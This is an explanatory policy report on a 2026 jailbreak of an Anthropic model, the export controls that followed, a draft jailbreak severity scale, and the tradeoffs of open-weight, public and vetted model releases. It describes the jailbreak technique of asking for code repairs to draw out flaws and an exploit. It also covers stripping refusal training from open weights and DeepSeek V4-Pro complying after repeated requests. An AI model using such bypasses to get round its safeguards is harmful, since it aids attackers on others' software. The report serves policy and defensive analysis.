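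The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, but not about whether it withdrew the model when first asked. By Friday afternoon, the offer to let Anthropic fix the fault instead of withdrawing the model was of little use, because a company can hardly train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes.

Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

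The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic when it widened access to Mythos, particularly to a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The government might have handled the jailbreak report differently if it had been on better terms with Anthropic.

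### What the bypass produced

Katie Moussouris, the critic of secrecy agreements in bounty programmes, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it when asked. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts that test the repairs, by hand and in several steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

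Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and confirm that the repair works, and in her view Fable 5 was doing that. But Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same kind of request to look for weaknesses in someone else's software.

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match Fable 5 on the flaws in the report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tested, including the smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing that weaker models couldn't provide.

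The comparison doesn't show what the same request might have obtained on harder code. Flaws that are already known, or that researchers planted for a test, are often easy to find. A better test would check whether asking Fable 5 for a repair gets it to reveal flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the results it gives concern only the flaws in the report.

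This gap may explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while officials seem to have judged it by the strength of the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. On that reasoning, it doesn't matter that Haiku could write the same demonstration, because bypassing Haiku's safeguards would not give access to anything more dangerous.

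How much a minor bypass should worry officials depends on how often testers find one in a well-protected model. Suppose they would find one within days in 95 out of 100 models with a serious weakness and in 90 out of 100 without one. An official who put the chance of a serious weakness at 50 per cent should then raise it only to about 51 per cent after testers find a bypass. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks, so the Amazon report alone was weak evidence of a larger failure. UK AISI's pre-launch results were probably a better reason for concern.

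### Opinion outside the company and the government

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it, and the signatories included employees of Google, Nvidia and Adobe. They accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that these models are uniquely good at it. They also argued that withdrawing the best tools would hurt defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

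The letter is good evidence of what practitioners wanted, but weaker evidence about the bypass. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and acknowledged that the other signatories had not. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the controls.

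In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz denies that there was a jailbreak but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because the government could not have checked Anthropic's claims within an afternoon, and a voluntary pause of a few days would have disrupted customers less than the shutdown that followed. But a company that withdraws a model whenever someone reports a bypass would rarely have a model on sale, since testers find minor bypasses in every system.

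The order's legal basis was also in doubt. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground". His concern applied especially to services whose users send requests to a model but never receive a copy of it. The shutdown ended without a court ruling on the question.

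### The repair and the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100, including federal agencies. The more dangerous version came back first, probably because officials can approve a list of named organisations more easily than a service open to anyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

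In the meantime, Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If one attempt in 100 got through, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. That matters little if the attacker gets only help that other models give without a jailbreak.

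Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Her first prediction was wrong for the reported technique, but her second was right, since the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can weigh it against the benefit. In a later article, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power while the bugs remain.

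Anthropic reports that CAISI thought highly of both the original and the repaired versions of Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own specialists had a favourable view of the safeguards that had prompted its order. The two judgements don't strictly conflict, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but CAISI's view makes it harder to argue that Anthropic had been careless.

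Anthropic soon loosened its restrictions on searching for vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that anyone may use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, also allows this. Both models still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need these searches because they often lack the source code. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

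Within three months, Anthropic was offering every user much of the help that Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get. This fits Anthropic's claim that the help was never very dangerous. But Anthropic itself decided to allow it, and other companies' models had improved by then, which reduced the advantage an attacker could gain from Fable 5.1.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale meant to provide one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

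Assessors score a jailbreak on each of the scale's four criteria and add the scores to get a level. They may then raise the level if the sum understates the danger, for example because no fix is possible soon, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a basic attack already taught in common tutorials is a CJS-0.

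The table applies the criteria to the Amazon finding. The scores are unofficial illustrations based on the accounts by Anthropic and Moussouris.

| Criterion | What it measures | Illustrative score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | Low | It revealed several flaws, but by one kind of request |
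| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Medium | The request needs no skill, but the researchers did several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | High | It is an ordinary request, and newspapers described it |

On these scores the finding is a CJS-0, whatever the last three rows contain. If the capability gain were even slightly above zero, those rows would count, and the high discoverability score would raise the total. The result therefore depends on whether the capability gain is zero, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. The scale helps them locate that disagreement, but someone both trust still has to measure the gain.

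A score of zero also doesn't mean that the safeguards worked. Anthropic's post introducing the scale lists exploit development among the requests that Fable 5 should block, even though defenders do it too. The single demonstration that Amazon obtained seems to fall into that category. It is probably fairest to call this a real jailbreak with no known uplift. The government alleged something more serious, while Moussouris and Mowshowitz don't accept even this much.

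A few days earlier, CNAS had suggested its own criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's, but depth measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, through a whole conversation or during long tasks by an agent. That would distinguish the Amazon finding, in which people did much of the work between requests, from UK AISI's more worrying progress with agents. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, which would mean the developer no longer made the decisive measurement.

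### What Anthropic promised the government

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms of the model's return in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

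Anthropic has committed to giving government testers early access to both a new model and its safeguards when the model significantly advances capabilities that matter to national security. The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its fixes so that officials can test them independently. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

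Early testing could prevent a repeat of the June suspension, but it offers no guarantee. Anthropic says the US government took part in red-teaming Fable 5 before the launch. There seems to have been no agreed procedure for handling a jailbreak found after release. Notifying officials quickly would help, provided that the recipients can judge how serious the jailbreak is.

The effects reached OpenAI later in June, when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A person familiar with the Fable 5 order had already described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process and applies equally to all developers.

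### How far the case generalises

Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake and was preparing to go public. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models, measured the new classifier and summarised CAISI's opinion. Moussouris independently supports its description of the technique, but her article includes no comparative test results. The government's case rests largely on a few public remarks by Sacks and on anonymous officials, so the government may have had better evidence than it disclosed.

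The case does not help settle whether stronger models are easier to jailbreak. It concerns one technique on one model, and a weaker model with the same strict filters might have complied with the same request. It is also a poor example of what happens when many members of the public probe a model. Professional researchers at a company that already had access to Mythos found the bypass, and they could have done the same work before the launch.

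The suspension shows that even a minor safeguard failure can have more serious consequences when the model is more capable. Officials took no action over weaker models that gave the same help freely, but cut off Fable 5 because of what the underlying model might do without its safeguards. Developers of the strongest models therefore have a reason to block more harmless requests than the risk of misuse alone would justify, since they may lose the right to sell a model over a bypass with no proven uplift.

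## Comparing open weights, public services and vetted access

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours of the government's order because users sent requests to a service and never held a copy of the model. Kimi K2.7, which could identify the same software flaws, was an open-weight model, and people already had copies that no government could have taken back.

How a developer releases a model determines who can look for weaknesses, what they can change and whether anyone can fix the weaknesses they find.

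| | Open weights | Public service | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can probe the model | Anyone who can download and run it, in private | Anyone with an account, until the company closes it | People and organisations the company has approved |
| What they can change | Everything, including the weights | Their requests, files and settings, and sometimes some training through an API | Much the same, but with some safeguards already lifted |
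| Repair after release | Reaches only people who choose to install a new version | Reaches every user | Reaches every user |
| Withdrawal | Impossible | Possible at any time | Possible for one user or for all |

### What a person with the weights can do

Suppose the maker of the cooking assistant that must not give nut recipes publishes the assistant's weights, along with a filter that blocks any mention of nuts. Because the filter is a separate program, anyone can run the assistant at home without it. The maker never sees that person's requests and has no account to close.

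Refusal training adjusts some of the model's own weights, so a user can't simply leave it out. But anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to undo the training. This usually takes little computing power, because the model still contains the information and has only been trained to withhold it.

If the maker later publishes a version with better safeguards, someone who wants nut recipes will keep the old one. The news site Forkast makes this point about Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026: people can copy its 1.4 terabytes of weights and run them on machines with no outside connection. A portable hard drive can hold that much. Running a model this large takes expensive chips, but an attacker can rent them.

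An attacker running their own copy of the model also doesn't risk being caught by the developer and losing their account. They can keep trying jailbreaks until one works, though removing the model's refusals would normally be quicker.

### What the safeguards hold back

The claim that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise comes from the written summary of Davies's talk. He did not give the number in the talk itself, and the summary does not identify the models compared. If the closed model was the one that resisted jailbreaking in biology for five hours, the open one would have lasted 20 minutes. A comparison with a poorly defended closed model would have produced a much smaller ratio.

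The time needed for a jailbreak is in any case an odd measure for open models, since an attacker can remove the refusals instead. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what models would do afterwards. The researchers, all at FAR.AI, estimated a model's "effective dangerous capability" with a simple product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

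Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model helps with. The safety gap is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them.

In biology, the original Llama 3 models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95 per cent, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy increased with model size, from about 55 per cent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent at 405 billion.

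Suppose both of those models complied with 5 per cent of requests before their safeguards were removed and 95 per cent afterwards. They would look almost equally safe at first, scoring 0.03 and 0.04, but their scores would rise to 0.52 and 0.81 once the safeguards were gone. A developer who tests an open model only in its original state will therefore miss most of the extra danger that comes with size.

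The product is a rough estimate. It assumes that a model will answer harmful questions as accurately as it answers harmless exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive retraining. One method of removing refusals made answers to ordinary questions noticeably worse, but another did not.

Some newer open models have few refusals to remove, at least in computer security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. UK AISI found similar behaviour in two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests.

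### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are much weaker than the best closed ones, their missing safeguards matter less. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. On short, separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a long attack against a simulated network, it matched one released almost seven months before it. The institute had earlier measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

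Other estimates are broadly similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 that far behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

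A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best US models turned about half of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, but Kimi K3 did so with none. The testers had switched off the filters on the US models, so these results compare the models' abilities rather than the help an ordinary customer could get.

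Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest closed models. If each run independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeating the attack is also cheap on some open models. UK AISI estimated that a run of this kind cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Failed runs might alert the target on a real network, but the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

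These lags may not last. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has recorded, and the institute does not claim to know how soon open models will make similar jumps. Its tests covered only computer security, so they don't show how far open models lag in biology.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

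Anyone with the weights can undo refusal training, so the developer of an open model may do better to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dual-use biology.

The filtering software searched every document for a list of suspect terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training data. The strictest filter removed all the others. In the last phase of training, a milder filter used a small classifier to check the suspect documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

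The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had removed, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps of extra training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. A few hundred steps are usually enough to defeat methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

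Models trained without dangerous information could still use it when someone included it in a prompt. A search tool could also supply it automatically. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this problem. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing facts.

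It is also unclear how well the method would work on much stronger models, which might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. A filtered model would be less useful to the virologists and toxicologists who need the deleted material for legitimate work.

Moonshot AI tried something similar on a much larger commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model's hacking ability rising late in training. It traced the rise to security material in the training data, removed that material from two training stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts.

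The test required each model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. With up to three attempts per flaw, the version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 shown by the version without the cuts.

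Hacking skills may be harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge because they depend so much on ordinary programming, as the Amazon researchers' requests to Fable 5 showed. The biology test used by O'Brien and colleagues covers more specialised facts, which a developer can leave out of training without damaging the model's other abilities.

Moonshot ran the comparison on its own private test. The two scores also don't show whether a modest amount of extra training would restore the lost ability, which matters more for an open model than its score at release.

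### The case for open weights

Open models have benefits that a company's service can't easily match. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A small business can adapt one to its work and keep using the same version for years. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has long campaigned for open software, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Competition from open models also restrains prices. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much.

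Safety research also depends on open models. UK AISI uses them for studies that require access to the weights. Panfilov and colleagues could remove the safeguards from their attacking models only because they had the weights. An outsider testing a closed model has to work within the limits its developer sets.

Defenders of computer systems also have reasons to want open models. Moonshot argues that these models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Such teams may be unable to send their code to a foreign company, and may be frustrated by filters that block harmless requests. An open model also keeps working if a government intervenes. Sobhan reports that after the export control order in June, some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI. An open model cannot be recalled, which makes a dangerous one hard to deal with but also protects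 legitimate users from such a switch.

Supporters of openness also argue that only uplift should count against a release. Anthropic applied the same test to the Fable 5 jailbreak. The difficulty is choosing what to compare a new model with.

Moonshot justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But those models have filters, account controls and reviewers, so attackers can't freely use their full capabilities. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a better comparison because it is also open. By Moonshot's count, it scored 85.7 per cent on the same hacking test, compared with 81 per cent for the released K3.1 Pro and 90.5 per cent for the unrestricted version. On that evidence, releasing the unrestricted version would have raised the level of freely available hacking ability, and removing the data prevented that.

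Even with the right comparison, developers can use the argument to justify a long series of small increases in risk. Suppose each new open model gives attackers 5 per cent more help than the last, and each developer reasonably describes 5 per cent as negligible. After ten releases, attackers have 63 per cent more help than at the start. To track the total, a regulator would need to compare each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with the previous model.

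*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models for similar reasons. Openness has real benefits, but a release is irreversible. Most open models are too weak to add much to the danger, so restricting them would be hard to justify. The case for caution applies to a few of the strongest models, where delaying release by a few months could give defenders time to prepare.

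### Who gets vetted access

A delay is useful only if defenders can use the strongest models in the meantime. Anthropic tried to give them this access in April 2026. It decided that the increase in Claude Mythos Preview's abilities was too large for a general release, so it offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It planned to use what it learned to design the safeguards for later models. In one test reported by Axios, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, so a company that waits weeks to install a patch could be attacked before it does.

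By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI each had separate programmes for security and for biology.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply and pass checks | Advanced security work on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
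| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science researchers that Anthropic approves | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI, trusted access for computer security | Individuals who verify their identity, and teams whose company applies | Fewer restrictions on security work |
| OpenAI, life science special access | Selected institutions that already have service agreements | A less restricted version for beneficial research |

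Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can apply to the life sciences programme, but in September a page from the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) described the programme as invitation-only. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. This test is sensible because a laboratory that already handles dangerous material safely has staff and rules for preventing misuse, but it favours large institutions.

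Governments can also impose vetted access. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the US government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company considered "optimal". The restricted stage lasted only a few weeks, and the model was on general release by mid-July. That is enough time for partners to test the model and fix a few urgent flaws, but not for most organisations to search all their software.

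There is much less evidence of what these programmes achieve than of what the models can do. HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reported that researchers with Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug discovery, but the claim came from Anthropic's own launch. For security, useful evidence would include how many serious flaws participants fixed before anyone exploited them, compared with how many they would have found using the public model. The number of approved accounts that the companies later had to close would also be useful.

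### Stolen accounts, excluded defenders and company power

The risk of a stolen account grows with the size of the programme. Suppose one approved account in 10,000 is stolen each year. A programme with 2,500 accounts then has a 22 per cent chance of at least one theft a year. With 50,000 accounts, the chance is over 99 per cent. A company that admits more defenders should therefore expect some misuse and plan to detect it.

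Organised groups can obtain accounts in large numbers. According to Forkast, Anthropic has made public accusations involving about 24,000 apparently fraudulent accounts. Identity checks should make this harder in a vetted programme, though nobody has published figures showing by how much. The company running the programme can at least monitor approved accounts and shut them down, which it could not do with open weights.

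Strict vetting has the opposite problem of leaving out people who need protection. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to apply on their behalf, and a small hospital abroad may use the same vulnerable software as a large American bank. When the government allowed Mythos 5 to return in June, the first organisations to get it back were American. When a few large companies repair a flaw in shared software, other users are protected only if those companies share what they find and the users install the repair.

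Vetting also gives the developer considerable power. The developer chooses who may use the strongest model, sets the price and can withdraw access from a customer who depends on it. Anthropic now runs a security product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5.2, so it may have to decide whether to approve its competitors for access. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring developers to publish their criteria and allow appeals to someone outside the company.

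The developer may also control who can check its judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's report on the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, notes that the company gave outside organisations a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. The reviewers asked for one because the company's conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence. With open weights, they could have run their own tests without the company's permission.

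### The weakest-model problem

An attacker can choose a model with weaker safeguards. Suppose the strongest model could give 100 units of help and the best unguarded one could give 80. Perfect safeguards on the strongest model would then deny the attacker only 20 units. If the unguarded model could give only 30, the same safeguards would deny 70. A company can therefore improve its defences every year and still prevent less harm, if unguarded models catch up faster than its defences improve.

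The unguarded model may be open, or it may be a closed model whose developer has spent little on safeguards, as FAR.AI's comparison of four companies suggested. Boko Haram's AI units could simply switch chatbots, but experience on the cybercrime forums suggests that many attackers who moved to open models were clearly worse off.

UK AISI thinks it will be very difficult to ensure that every model above a given level of ability has good safeguards, because the cost of building such a model falls quickly. It regards strong safeguards on the leading models as a way to gain an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a new ability but most attackers can't yet use it cheaply.

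The length of the buffer affects how many flaws defenders can repair before attackers gain the same abilities. Suppose defenders with vetted access repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. About 9 per cent of the flaws will be left if an unguarded model with the same abilities appears after seven months, and 25 per cent if it appears after four. On this assumption, the shortening of the lag that UK AISI observed could almost triple the number of flaws left for attackers.

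Developers can train their own model on a closed model's answers, a technique known as distillation, which can help them catch up. According to Forkast, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this covertly and on a large scale with Fable. If the accusation is true, some of the abilities that Anthropic worked hard to guard reached an open model through ordinary-looking requests. Safeguards against dangerous questions would not necessarily stop this, because answers to routine programming questions can also be useful training material.

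### Minimum standards and approval before release

If safety depends on the weakest model, rules that apply to every developer are attractive. FAR.AI's minimum standard is one proposal, but it would need changes for open weights, because a model could withstand every prompt in the test and still stop refusing after someone retrained it. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend testing open models with their safeguards removed. A standard based on such tests would limit the abilities a published model may have, which is much more demanding than limiting what it will readily say.

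In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and FAR.AI asked the US Senate for binding standards written by the government, with mandatory independent audits. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. An executive order signed in June had set up such a voluntary arrangement, under which developers may offer the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

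By 4 December, three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | What would happen before release |
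|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

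The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties.

Companies that favour regulation don't necessarily favour these versions of it. Anthropic has called for a legal power to block unsafe releases, but in October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

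Requiring approval before release makes the most sense for open weights, because a mistaken approval is permanent. If a regulator approves a public service by mistake, it can order the service to close, as the Commerce Department in effect did with Fable 5. But requiring approval could heavily burden universities and small developers, so a sensible law would probably apply only to models above a high threshold of ability.

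An American law would also have limited reach. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the maker of GLM-5.2 are Chinese companies, and anyone can copy a model they publish abroad. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on using foreign open models could keep them out of American businesses, but criminals would have little reason to obey it. Broad protection would require agreement between the countries that produce the strongest open models.

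Time is a problem even within the United States. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, by the time most of the Act applies they will match closed models that nobody has yet released. The White House is moving faster on external audits and has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.
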